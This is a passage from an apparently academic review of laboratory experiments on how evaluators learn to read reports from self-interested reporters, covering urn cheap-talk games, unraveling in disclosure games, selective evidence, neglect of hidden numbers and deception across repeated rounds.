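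In principle, an evaluator could have got these ratings right without thinking about honesty. After every round he learned which urn had been used, so he could have counted how often a wrong blue report came from the informative urn. But the average evaluator saw only about five wrong blue reports at the 80% prior in the whole session. By the earlier formula for telling two rates apart, he would need about 75 to distinguish 30% from 44% with a 10% risk of error. Some of the error in the ratings could therefore come from a lack of evidence. To find out how much, we need to know what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from the same rounds.

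### What each round reveals

The paper's appendices describe such a reasoner. After each round he knows the report, the core and the urn. In the model, these combinations fall into four kinds of event. In the table, q is the prior, and the last two columns use the truthful shares of 49% and 37%.

| Event | What the evaluator sees | Chance of the event | 60% prior | 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
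| Positive | Any orange report | f(3 − 2q)/4 | 22% | 13% |
| Negative | Blue report, orange core, informative urn | (1 − f)(1 − q)/2 | 10% | 6% |
| Muddy | Blue report, uninformative urn | (2 − f)/4 | 38% | 41% |
| Neutral | Blue report, blue core, informative urn | q/2 | 30% | 40% |

A positive event proves that the reporter was truthful, since a misreporter never reports orange. A negative event proves that she misreported, because the shell must have been orange. A neutral event doesn't distinguish the two plans, since both produce a blue report when the shell is blue. A muddy event is inconclusive, but it is twice as likely under misreporting, because a misreporter always says blue when the urn is uninformative and a truthful reporter does so only half the time.

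Only the positive and negative events show conclusively whether the reporter was truthful. Together they make up 32% of rounds at the 60% prior and 19% at the 80% prior, or about ten and six of the 32 rounds that an evaluator plays at each prior. Evaluators therefore have the least evidence about honesty at the 80% prior, where misreporting is most common.

The clear cases are also a biased sample. At the 80% prior, a truthful reporter reveals her plan in 35% of rounds and a misreporter in only 10%. An evaluator who counted only the rounds that revealed the plan would conclude that 67% of reporters were truthful at the 80% prior and 68% at the 60% prior. Both estimates are much too high, and he would miss the difference between the priors.

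The muddy events correct this bias. Suppose that the evaluator starts out thinking every value of f equally likely, then sees p positive, n negative and m muddy events. His belief about f should then be proportional to

f^p × (1 − f)^n × (1 − f/2)^m

Thirty-two rounds at the 80% prior produce roughly four positive, two negative and thirteen muddy events. The most likely value of f is then 36%, almost exactly the true share. Without the muddy events, it would be 67%. So the feedback was informative enough to lead a perfect reasoner toward the true share, but only if he recognized that a blue report from an uninformative urn is mild evidence of misreporting, which is not obvious.

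### Two ways of learning from the same rounds

Meloso and colleagues simulated two kinds of learner and gave them the same histories as the real evaluators. Both start out treating every value of f as equally likely. The Bayesian learner then updates using the formula above. The naive learner takes every accurate report as proof that the reporter was truthful and every inaccurate one as proof that she misreported.

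| Blue report | People | Bayesian learner | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 60% prior | 54.4% | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| Inaccurate, 60% prior | 35.4% | 37.2% | 33.2% |
| Accurate, 80% prior | 56.4% | 56.1% | 61.6% |
| Inaccurate, 80% prior | 30.2% | 38.0% | 27.7% |

The Bayesian learner rates accurate blue reports lower, and inaccurate ones higher, at the 80% prior than at the 60% prior. People and the naive learner did the opposite. In regressions that allow for differences between evaluators, people's ratings rose by 1.9 points for accurate blue reports and fell by 4.3 for inaccurate ones. The corresponding changes were a rise of 1.8 and a fall of 5.6 for the naive learner, and a fall of 1.3 and a rise of 3.3 for the Bayesian learner.

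The naive rule goes wrong because reports can be accurate more often without being more honest. Blue cores are more common at the 80% prior, and most reporters say blue, so more reports are accurate there. In the experiment, 66% of reports were accurate at the 60% prior and 76% at the 80% prior, and a naive learner interprets the increase as a rise in honesty. His rule has some basis at the 60% prior, where truthful reporters are right 75% of the time and misreporters only 60%. At the 80% prior, misreporters are right more often than truthful reporters, so an accurate report is, if anything, slight evidence of misreporting.

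The simulations also show how much of the evaluators' error comes from limited evidence. After a wrong blue report at the 80% prior, the correct figure is 44%, but the Bayesian learner's estimate is 38% because it has had too few rounds to move far from its starting belief. That accounts for about six of the 14 points by which people fell short. A careful reasoner with the same information would have avoided the other eight.

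The naive rule fits people's ratings imperfectly. The Bayesian learner's average is closer to people's in three of the table's four rows, and the naive rule is much closer only in the last. Under the naive rule, ratings of wrong blue reports should also fall with experience at both priors, but they rose at the 60% prior. The case for the naive rule is that it matches the direction of the differences between priors, which the Bayesian model gets wrong. It is probably best seen as a tendency that affects some evaluators' ratings, not as a rule that people follow exactly.

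### Confusion, punishment and other explanations

Simple confusion about the game does not explain the result. Meloso and colleagues grouped the 38 evaluators who had rated every combination of report and core at least once. About 63% of them typically gave the correct ratings of 67% and 0 after orange reports, where the answer does not depend on the reporter's strategy. These competent evaluators split into two groups on blue reports. One group barely reacted to accuracy, typically giving about 51% after a correct report and 42% after a wrong one, at both priors. The other reacted strongly and produced the reversal. Its typical rating of a wrong blue report fell from 39% at the 60% prior to 34% at the 80% prior, while its rating of a correct one rose from 52% to 58%. Evidently, people who reason well about urns can still misjudge reporters, but only some of the evaluators in this experiment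 confused accuracy with honesty.

The other 37% made poor inferences even after orange reports. Their answers pull the averages towards 50% and make it harder to say what the typical evaluator believed.

A second explanation is that evaluators knew what reporters were doing and wanted to punish those who turned out wrong. Punishing them cost little. Under the payment rule, an evaluator who says 30% when 44% is correct lowers his chance of winning 75 cents by about two percentage points, so he gives up about 1.5 cents to take 14 cents from the reporter. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators might reward accuracy or punish inaccuracy more when they detect more misreporting, but acknowledge that their design cannot test this.

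Other experiments make it plausible that evaluators take accuracy for honesty. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, found that people judged others by their luck even when they could see exactly how much effort the others had made, so the bias cannot be a mistake about what the others did. In Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini's *Why Blame?* (2013), an agent chose between a lottery and a safe payment on someone else's behalf. The people who received the money blamed the agent for the lottery's result even if the agent had chosen the safe payment.

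Evaluators misread the reporting strategy if they confused accuracy with honesty, but they read it correctly if they were punishing suspected misreporting. In that case, the estimates of f measure their annoyance rather than their beliefs. Because those estimates come entirely from ratings, they cannot distinguish the two explanations. Asking evaluators directly what share of reporters they think are truthful would help. Meloso and colleagues suggest computerised reporters for future work, which would also help because people have little reason to punish a computer.

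The random pairing limits the result too. Each evaluator met about a dozen different reporters without knowing which was which, so evaluators could learn only how truthful reporters were on average. Fixed pairs would let each evaluator study one reporter's strategy, but would also give the reporter a reason to respond to the evaluator's ratings.

Evaluators did better in a related experiment. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, had two-person committees decide whether to go ahead with a risky project. Evaluators then rated the members' ability without knowing whether the decision had been right. When they could also read the members' statements of confidence, their ratings were close to rational, and they gave suitably little weight to positive statements from members whose pay depended on the ratings. When they saw only the decision,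 their ratings were too low on average. People may discount a known motive more sensibly when they aren't distracted by the outcome, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many ways.

### How the error changes the reporter's incentives

A reporter who has seen an orange shell at the 80% prior can expect a correct evaluator to rate her 50% if she says blue and 29% if she says orange, so misreporting gains her about 22 points. The errors of the evaluators in the experiment cut this gain by about half, to 10 points, since she could expect them to rate her 45% for saying blue and 35% for saying orange.

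An evaluator who understands that blue reports are mostly uninformative at this prior should not think much worse of someone whose blue report turns out wrong. An evaluator who takes accuracy for honesty marks the reporter down heavily, which makes a false "blue" riskier. But this accounts for only about five of the 11 points by which the gain shrank. The other six come from the ratings of orange reports, mainly because evaluators gave wrong ones 17% instead of the correct 0, which made honesty safer than it should have been.

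At the 60% prior, misreporting would have gained a little over one point against a correct evaluator. Against the real evaluators it lost 2.4 points, so reporters had almost no reason to prefer either strategy.

In their 2019 version, Meloso and colleagues conclude that the evaluators' bias improves the transmission of information. The reporters' incentive did improve, but an effect on their behaviour is harder to find. The evidence comes from further sessions in which reporters faced computerised evaluators. Some of these always believed the report. Others started with an open-minded prior and used Bayesian updating to learn from the reporters they met, while a third kind kept that prior throughout.

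| Evaluator | Truthful plans, 60% prior | Truthful plans, 80% prior |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 37% |
| Credulous computer | 65% | 34% |
| Learning computer | 47% | 36% |
| Computer with a fixed, open-minded belief | 44% | 35% |

At the 80% prior, the share of truthful plans was about the same with people as with any of the computers. Misreporting would have gained roughly 20 points against an evaluator who gave the same ratings as the simulated Bayesian learner, twice the gain against people, but the smaller gain against people did not visibly increase honesty. These figures also suggest that a dislike of deceiving other people can't be the whole reason a third of plans stayed truthful when misreporting would have earned more points, because reporters were no more likely to mislead a computer.

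Only trust at the 60% prior made a clear difference. Against a credulous computer, a reporter who had seen an orange shell gained 22 points by being honest, and 65% of plans were truthful. The learning computers' initial beliefs also favoured honesty, but only by about one point. Reporters misreported 46% of the time in their first block, so the computers' trust never rose enough to make honesty clearly worthwhile.

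In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari, one of the researchers, recommends that evaluators tie their evaluations to whether an expert's statements prove accurate. The experiment supports this advice when outcomes are uncertain, a condition the paper itself attaches, because a reporter who wants to be right should then report what she sees. It does not support the advice when outcomes are predictable, since at the 80% prior a reporter paid only for accuracy would do best to say "blue" every time and would be rewarded for hiding her information.

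## Learning what silence and selected evidence mean

A reporter who cannot lie can still mislead by leaving things out. *Concealment* means saying nothing about evidence one has, as when a restaurant with a poor hygiene grade doesn't post it. *Selection* means showing only the best evidence, as when a job applicant with ten former managers names the one who liked her. In both cases, the evaluator has to work out what the missing evidence probably looked like. In experiments, people tend to imagine it as better than it was. Feedback after every round can bring their average guess about concealed evidence close to the truth, but they may still not learn how reporters decide when to stay silent.

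### Why silence should mean the worst

Suppose a reporter has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can show it or stay silent. An evaluator then tries to guess the number accurately, while the reporter wants the guess to be as high as possible. By the unraveling argument described earlier, reporters with a 4 or a 5 disclose first, because if everyone stayed silent the evaluator would guess only 3. Those with a 3 disclose next, then those with a 2, so the evaluator should guess 1 when a reporter stays silent.

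The process cannot stop while reporters with different numbers stay silent. The evaluator would guess the average of their numbers, which is lower than the highest, so the reporter with the highest number would gain by disclosing it.

The argument assumes that the reporter certainly has the number, that showing it takes no effort or expense, and that the evaluator knows this. It also assumes that the evaluator lowers his guess as the reporters who remain silent have lower numbers. If he keeps guessing 2.2, reporters with a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding it, so the unraveling goes no further.

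### Forty-five rounds of secret numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), 324 people played this game for 45 rounds. The figures here come from the May 2018 revision of the working paper of the same title (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015). In each round, a computer paired people randomly and anonymously, then drew the number. The reporter either showed it to the evaluator or left the evaluator's screen blank, and the evaluator guessed the number in increments of half a unit.

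The experiment had three treatments. In one, 114 people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. Another 120 also got no feedback, but a random draw reassigned their roles every round. The last 90 also switched roles at random every round, and after each round they saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings. The table gives the average guess after a blank screen, followed by the average number that reporters had concealed.

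| Treatment | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.33 / 1.81 | 2.21 / 1.78 | 2.18 / 1.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.46 / 1.88 | 2.25 / 1.83 | 2.09 / 1.67 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 2.19 / 1.90 | 1.90 / 1.62 | 1.50 / 1.46 |

Reporters showed more than 90% of their 4s and 5s and about 80% of their 3s, but only 45% of their 2s and 11% of their 1s. They had good reason to hide a 2. Reporters with fixed roles believed that evaluators guessed 2.27 on average after a blank screen, close to the true average of 2.24. Unraveling stalled because the evaluators' guesses stayed above 2.

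Without feedback and with fixed roles, the error grew from 0.43 to 0.59 between the middle and the last 15 rounds, because reporters disclosed more while evaluators' guesses hardly changed. Higher stakes made little difference. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one more decision, evaluators lost about 9% of the most they could expect to earn, compared with 10.5% before.

With feedback, the average guess in the last 15 rounds was almost exactly right, partly because errors cancelled out. The typical guess was still about half a unit from the best one available, compared with 0.8 to 0.9 without feedback. Full unraveling, in which silence would mean 1, had still not occurred, but evaluators with feedback judged much more accurately what silence meant from the reporters they actually faced.

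### The right guess without the right beliefs

After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked people how often reporters had disclosed each number. In the feedback treatment, the average answer for a 2 was 32%, and the true rate was 50%. For a 3, the average answer was 66%, and the true rate was 85%. Errors were similar in the other two treatments, where the average answers for a 2 were 27% and 28%, and the true rates were 42% and 43%.

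These answers imply what a blank screen should mean. Someone who thinks reporters disclose a 1 in 20% of cases, a 2 in 40%, a 3 in 80%, and a 4 or a 5 always should expect concealed numbers to average

(0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 1.625

In the August 2016 revision, Jin and colleagues did this calculation for everyone whose roles had changed. The stated beliefs implied an average guess of 1.89 with feedback and 1.95 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the two groups' actual guesses differed by 0.59 in the last 15 rounds, so feedback had changed people's guesses far more than their stated beliefs about reporters.

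The belief question has two weaknesses, but neither explains the error well. People weren't paid for accuracy, but careless answers would tend to drift towards 50%, which was the correct answer for a 2. The question also asked about all 45 rounds, so people may have thought back to the early ones. But the 50% they missed was the true rate over all 45 rounds, and the rate in the later rounds was higher.

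An evaluator can reach the right guess more simply, without asking why the reporter stayed silent. If he guesses 2.5, learns that the number was 1 and earns little, he can guess lower next time. Economists call this *payoff-based learning*, as opposed to *belief-based learning*, in which people first work out what others are likely to do. The data fit payoff-based learning. Among people whose previous guess about a blank screen was 2, 2.5 or 3, those who learned that they had guessed too high cut their next guess by about 0.46 relative to those who had been exactly right. In the fixed-role group, which had no feedback, the corresponding cut was only 0.07. Stated beliefs were also less correlated with later guesses when people received feedback (0.37) than when they did not (0.59).

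These evaluators had learned to decode silence without recovering the reporting strategy, so their habit of guessing low would mislead them if the mix of numbers changed. At the feedback group's overall disclosure rates, concealed numbers average 1.7, but the average would rise to 2.2 if only 5% of draws were 1s. Jin and colleagues mention an experiment by Li and Schipper in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another.

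#### Did feedback reduce naivety?

Jin and colleagues changed their answer to this question between versions. In 2016 they concluded that feedback leads to equilibrium behaviour but "does not reduce strategic naïveté". They dropped that sentence from the 2018 revision, and in the published abstract they describe many evaluators as insufficiently sceptical "in the absence of repeated feedback".

The 2018 revision contains two new pieces of evidence for the change. One is a model that treats each evaluator's belief as a mixture of the correct belief and the "fully cursed" belief described earlier, in which silence carries no information. Without feedback and with fixed roles, the guesses fit a naive share of anywhere from 4% to 59%. With feedback, the range is 0.1% to 14%. But the model's estimate of naivety is based on the guesses, so it falls whenever they improve, whether or not people understand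 silence any better.

The other evidence comes from stated beliefs, which were significantly more accurate in the feedback group than in the fixed-role group after Jin and colleagues excluded 14 people. Those 14 people's stated beliefs looked naive but their guesses looked sophisticated, which is the combination in dispute. Six of them were in the feedback group and none were in the fixed-role group, so excluding them could only make feedback look better. The 2016 wording therefore seems to better describe what people believed about reporters, while the published wording fits how they guessed.

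Every group that received feedback also changed roles. Changing roles cannot explain the whole improvement, because in the last 15 rounds the group that changed roles without feedback still guessed 0.42 too high. But it may have made the feedback easier to use, since a person who has hidden a 2 knows one reason why a screen might be blank. Most evaluators outside the laboratory never act as reporters, and the experiment did not test whether feedback would work as well for them.

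#### Showing people the totals

Jin and colleagues also tested aggregate feedback. After round 45, the 210 people who had changed roles saw a table of how often reporters in their session had disclosed and concealed each number. They then played five more rounds.

The table held all the information needed to work out what silence had meant. In the group without feedback, half of all concealed numbers were 1s and nearly a third were 2s, for an average of 1.80. This group's guesses averaged 2.13 in the five rounds before they saw the table and 2.17 in the five rounds after, a change that was not significant and took them slightly further from the true average.

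The group that had received feedback went from 1.43 to 1.61, which could also be due to chance. The table was out of date for them because it covered all 45 rounds, in which concealed numbers averaged 1.68, but the average had fallen to 1.33 by the last five rounds. A person who used the table correctly could therefore have made a worse guess.

The result for the group without feedback is more informative, but it covers only one way of presenting totals, a table of counts that left people to work out the averages. None of the tests gave them the average concealed number, which would have required no reasoning. A smaller test in the 2016 revision showed 30 people the average *disclosed* number, which also had no significant effect.

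Describing the reporter's motive to people helped a little. In another small test, 34 people played against a computer that they knew would disclose a number whenever doing so would raise its earnings, given other people's latest guesses. Their guesses when the computer disclosed nothing fell by 0.2, less than half of the usual error.

Making concealment more conspicuous did not help evaluators interpret it. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, compared the one-number game with a version in which the reporter has two numbers and can show both, one or neither. Showing a 4 beside a blank space strongly suggests that the hidden number is low. Reporters expected evaluators to infer this, and they disclosed 33% of their 1s and 2s instead of 17%. But evaluators' guesses about concealed numbers stayed close to 3, the figure they would have chosen if silence meant nothing. Farina and Leccese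 also asked evaluators what they thought the concealed numbers were, paying them for accuracy, and found no significant change in those beliefs.

### Reading the best of fifty

An evaluator who sees selected evidence needs to know how much evidence the reporter could choose from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues studied this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), using a game in which the reporter has N pieces of evidence and may show up to K of them.

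An urn is either red or yellow, with equal probability. Each ball in it carries a letter. In the red urn, 45% of balls are As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds. In the yellow urn, the shares are reversed, so 10% are As. The reporter sees the urn's colour and N balls from it, then shows the evaluator up to K of those balls. The evaluator states the probability that the urn is red, under a payment rule that rewards him for stating what he believes. The reporter earns more when the evaluator states a higher probability.

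If the reporter can show one ball and always shows her best, an A is weaker evidence of a red urn as N rises. When N is 1, the chance of a red urn after an A is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. When N is 10, a reporter with a yellow urn has at least one A with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and a reporter with a red urn almost always has one.

| Balls available | Chance of red after an A | Chance of red after a B |
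|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | Almost 0% |

The meaning of a B changes even more with the number of balls the reporter has. From a reporter with one ball, a B is mildly good news, but from a reporter with ten it is very bad news, because it means she had no A to show. Having more evidence to choose from can therefore make a reporter's message either more or less informative.

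Farina and colleagues ran six treatments with 414 people, each of whom took part in only one. Everyone knew both N and K and kept the same role for 30 rounds, with new random pairs each round. After each round, both players saw the colour, all the balls the reporter could have shown, the ones she showed, the evaluator's answer and the payoffs. This feedback is far more informative than the outcome alone because it includes what the reporter left out.

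The results below come from the last 15 rounds. Optimism is the average difference between an evaluator's answer and how often the urn was red after the same message. It measures evaluators' errors about the reporters they met, whether or not those reporters followed the theory.

| K (may show) | N (available) | Share of the K slots used | Optimism, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 |
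| 1 | 10 | 100% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 12.1 |

When reporters had no more evidence than they could show, they concealed about a third of it. When they had plenty to choose from, they showed nearly as many pieces as they were allowed and relied on selecting which ones to include.

Evaluators became more sceptical of the same message as N rose. After a single A, their average answer was 82% when the reporter had one ball and 64% when she had 50. In three of the four comparisons with the N = K treatments, they made about two thirds of the best adjustment across all messages, and in the other they made about four fifths. So they noticed that the evidence was selected but did not discount it enough.

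Evaluators misjudged silence and selected evidence by similar amounts. In the two treatments where reporters could conceal evidence but not select it, evaluators were 10 and 15 points too optimistic after seeing no evidence. Selection still did more damage overall because evaluators encountered it in almost every round. Farina and colleagues show that a mix of fully sophisticated evaluators and evaluators who take both silence and selected evidence at face value can explain the pattern.

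Some reporters held back from exploiting selection. With K = 3, 9% of reporters at N = 10 and 17% at N = 50 were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow, which made messages more informative than the theory predicts. Evaluators missed much of this extra information. With K = 3 and N = 50, an ideal evaluator's answers would have had a 0.39 correlation with the urn's colour, compared with 0.15 for the actual answers.

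#### Learning over the rounds

In many of the treatments, evaluators grew more sceptical during the session, while reporters grew more selective. The comparison between values of N is weaker evidence of learning. Each person saw only one value and knew it from the start, so some of the extra scepticism could come from thinking about the instructions.

Much optimism survived at least 15 rounds of detailed feedback, although feedback had almost removed the average error in the secret-number game. The fixed roles may have contributed. Another likely reason is that the colour of one urn is weak evidence of whether an answer was too high. An evaluator who says 60% when the right answer is 50% will often see a red urn. He would need about 160 uses of the message to detect that error with a 10% risk of a mistake, by the earlier formula for telling two rates apart, but he had only 30 rounds. In the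 secret-number game, an evaluator who guesses 3 and then sees a 1 knows that the guess was too high. The urn evaluators could see the selection in every round, but they still had to work out what it implied.

#### Doubts about disclosure mandates

Jin and colleagues suggest that mandatory disclosure may be necessary where buyers get little feedback, for instance about the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen. Farina and colleagues are more doubtful. In their game, a mandate would force the reporter to show exactly K pieces of evidence. A reporter who has many more than K already shows K, and the mandate would still let her choose the best ones.

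Where N equals K, a mandate stops concealment, but it also stops deception-averse reporters from hiding an A when the urn is yellow, even though hiding it helps the evaluator. Farina and colleagues simulated a mandate for the treatment with one ball. If evaluators kept reading messages as before, the correlation between their answers and the truth would stay at 0.32. If they read unselected evidence correctly on average, it would rise to 0.34. The net effect depends on how many reporters are deception-averse, and real sellers may be less averse to deception than students in a laboratory.

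A regulator could instead limit the reporter's choice by specifying which evidence she must show. This can backfire, because a reporter with more evidence to choose from sometimes conveys more. Or the regulator could require more evidence, such as two letters of recommendation instead of one. Farina and colleagues' data only partly support their claim that this always benefits the evaluator. When reporters had ten balls, raising the number they had to show from 1 to 3 increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had 50, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that could be chance.

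### Evidence that doesn't come to mind

Evaluators might misread missing evidence because they cannot correct for it, or because they never think about it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) separated these explanations by replacing the reporter with a computer that followed a known rule. Participants had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting, so ignorance of the reporting strategy cannot explain their errors.

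Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the side they had chosen, and added some from the other side only if it would otherwise have shown fewer than three. If they had guessed "above", any number still hidden was therefore below 100 and had an expected value of 70.

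In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two numbers stayed hidden. The average of the visible numbers is 130, but the correct estimate fills each gap with a 70:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The median answer was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers, with two 70s in place of the hidden ones, and its median answer was 110. People could evidently do the arithmetic once the missing evidence was on the screen. Over all eight tasks, the error cut participants' expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

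Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers. The mean was about 0.5, but few participants consistently corrected halfway. Just over half used a stable method, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers. An average correction that is moderately too small can therefore come from a mix of evaluators who correct fully and evaluators who don't correct at all.

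Feedback did not reduce neglect. One group completed six practice tasks and saw the true average and their potential earnings after each pair, but did no better than others on the eight main tasks. Six tasks is little practice compared with 45 rounds of secret numbers, and the true average alone does not show why an estimate was wrong.

The main problem seems to have been that people didn't think about the hidden numbers. Even when the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, many people averaged only the numbers they could see. They should have counted each hidden number as 100, which requires no reasoning about the computer's choices.

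Participants neglected the hidden numbers less when the calculations were simpler, even though the hidden numbers were no easier to infer. Enke compared versions in which every hidden number had to be a 70. In the harder version, a participant might see 150, 104, 148 and 114, while in one easier version the participant would see 130 four times. Another easier version used two numbers in total instead of six. Both easier versions reduced neglect by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale, and the median participant in each ignored nothing. Enke argues that people who are busy with arithmetic have less attention left for what is missing.

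Reminding people on the decision screen to pay attention to the numbers they could not see also reduced neglect, by about half. The reminder contained no new facts about the rule or the hidden numbers, so these participants already knew enough to make a better estimate. A reminder would probably help less if an evaluator does not know how much evidence a reporter has, because noticing that evidence is missing helps only if the evaluator has some idea of what it might be.

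## Repeated dealings, known motives and visible strategies

In most of the experiments so far, evaluators met a new, anonymous reporter in every round. An evaluator who keeps the same reporter can study her record. He may also know what she stands to gain, or even see the rule she follows. Experiments have tested each of these advantages and found that they help less reliably than one might expect.

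### Telling the truth until it matters

A laboratory experiment in Paris, which ran from 2007 to 2019 with 417 participants, shows how a record of truthful reports can mislead. Each evaluator faced the same reporter for 20 periods. In each period the truth was 0 or 1, with equal probability. The reporter saw it and sent a 0 or a 1. The evaluator then chose any number from 0 to 1. If his number was a distance d from her message, he earned 1 − d² when the message was true and 1 − (1 − d)² when it was false. He therefore did best by setting d equal to his estimate of the probability that she was lying. After each period he learned whether she had lied. Period 5 counted five times as much as any other.

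One reporter in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people, who earned whatever the evaluator lost. In the main treatment, evaluators knew the share of computers and that human reporters lied half the time on average, but they didn't know how those reporters earned money. Everyone played five of these games, each with a new partner.

A human reporter can exploit the fifth period by telling the truth in the first four, so that she looks like a computer, and then lying. Human reporters did this in 28% of games, compared with 14% predicted by equilibrium theory and 3% expected if they lied at random. Those who used the tactic averaged 361 points over the first five periods, while those who lied sooner averaged 292.

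Evaluators should have been far more careful in period 5. Of the 500 games in this treatment, 212 reached that period without a lie. Computers account for 100 of those games and human reporters using the tactic for about 112, so practically every human who had told the truth four times lied the fifth time. The chance of a lie was therefore about 53%, but the average evaluator acted as if it were 29%, almost the same as in period 4.

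The experimenters explain this with a theory of deception that Ettinger and Jehiel published in 2010. In their theory, some evaluators know how often people lie overall and assume that the rate is the same in every period. A person who lies at random has only a one-in-16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row. After four true messages, such an evaluator therefore puts the chance that he is facing a human at

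(0.8 × 1/16) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 20%

and the chance of a lie in period 5 at half of that, or 10%. The table compares his estimates with those of an evaluator in equilibrium.

| Chance of a lie, if none so far | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming a constant lie rate | 40% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| In equilibrium | 39% | 31% | 20% | 8% | 35% |

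The two sets of estimates are similar until period 5, which matters most. Among evaluators who reached period 5 without seeing a lie, 57% followed the first pattern and kept trusting the reporter as much as before or more. Another 24% grew more trusting up to period 4 and then became more cautious. Over the first five periods, the cautious evaluators could expect to earn 695 points and the trusting ones 615.

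In some extra sessions, evaluators also stated how likely they thought their reporter was to be a computer. The trusting evaluators treated a true message in period 4 as good evidence of a computer, and one in period 5 as no stronger evidence. The cautious evaluators hardly changed their estimates after a true message in period 4 but changed them a great deal after one in period 5. The two groups evidently understood the reporting strategy differently, and only the smaller group had it roughly right.

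A clean record is weak evidence here because it only rules out reporters who would have lied when little was at stake. Suppose that 20% of reporters are computers that always tell the truth, 20% tell the truth until the important period and then lie, and 60% lie at random. After four true messages, few of the random liars remain, and the chance of a lie in the important period is 50%. After ten true messages, the chance would still be 50%, but an evaluator who assumes that reporters lie at a constant rate would estimate it at 0.2%. He would learn more from a shorter record of periods with stakes similar to those of the important one.

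The experimenters varied the game in several ways.

| Treatment | Reporters who told the truth, then lied in period 5 | Evaluators who became cautious in period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Main treatment | 28% | 24% |
| 10% computers instead of 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Period 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 30% |
| No limit on the number of lies | 28% | 24% |
| Evaluators know the reporters' payoffs | 19% | 25% |
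| Game ends after period 5 | 5% | 18% |

In the main treatment, each human reporter had to tell between 9 and 11 lies over the 20 periods. Removing that rule (fourth row) changed nothing important. The results in the second and third rows count against equilibrium theory, which predicts that the tactic becomes much rarer with fewer computers and more common with higher stakes.

Ettinger and Jehiel's theory doesn't explain the last row either, and the experimenters acknowledge that neither theory does. When the game ended with the important period, human reporters seem to have lied more or less at random. The result for longer games is still a warning, because only about a quarter of human reporters were enough to make a clean record nearly useless as a guide to period 5.

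### Learning from deception and from motives

Evaluators as a group changed little with repeated play. In the main treatment, 56% stayed trusting in period 5 in both the first two games and the last two. But in the last two games, 30% of those who had already fallen victim to the tactic became cautious in period 5, compared with 3% of those who had not. Because the computer matched people at random, whether an evaluator had been deceived before was largely luck, so the difference is good evidence that people learn from being deceived. However, the two groups together provided only a few dozen observations.

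Evaluators who knew that human reporters profited from their mistakes were no safer at first. In that treatment, the tactic earned reporters 375 points in the first game and 386 in the second, compared with 298 and 257 for other strategies. From the third game on, it had no reliable advantage. Among evaluators who had met a deceiver, 57% became cautious in period 5, compared with 16% of those who had not. Knowing the motive seems to have helped people understand a deception afterward more than foresee one.

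Disclosing a motive can also change what the reporter says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up the difference. In the Paris experiment, the reporter could send only a 0 or a 1, so she could not exaggerate more once her motive was known. Disclosure was therefore more likely to help there than with an adviser who can name any figure.

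### Seeing what the reporter would have said

An evaluator who keeps the same reporter might also learn faster if he could see how she would have answered questions that never came up. *Online Appendix to Information Transmission Under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2019) describes a test of such strategy feedback.

In their game, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The reporter knows which it is and says "invest" or "don't". The evaluator then invests fully, partially or not at all. The reporter always wants the evaluator to invest more. Full investment gives the evaluator the highest payoff if the investment is good and nothing if it is bad, while partial investment guarantees him two thirds of the highest payoff. He should therefore invest fully only if the chance of a good investment is above two thirds.

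Reporters were not clearly more honest when they kept the same evaluator. When the investment was bad, they said "invest" about 68% of the time with the same evaluator and about 79% of the time with a new one every round, a difference that could be due to chance.

One obstacle is that an honest reporter can show her honesty only when the investment is bad, since almost every reporter recommends a good one. In the strategy-feedback treatment, the reporter chose in advance what to say about a good investment and about a bad one, and the evaluator saw both answers after the round. He could therefore identify an honest plan after one round, even if the investment had been good.

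The table shows the results for the last eight games, together with those of a third treatment in which partners could chat about how to play.

| | Same partner | Same partner, strategy feedback | Same partner, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter says "don't" when the investment is bad | 26% | 32% | 80% |
| Chance that the investment is good after "invest" | 57% | 59% | 83% |
| Evaluator invests fully after "invest" | 25% | 30% | 83% |
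| Evaluator invests fully when the investment is good | 28% | 35% | 86% |

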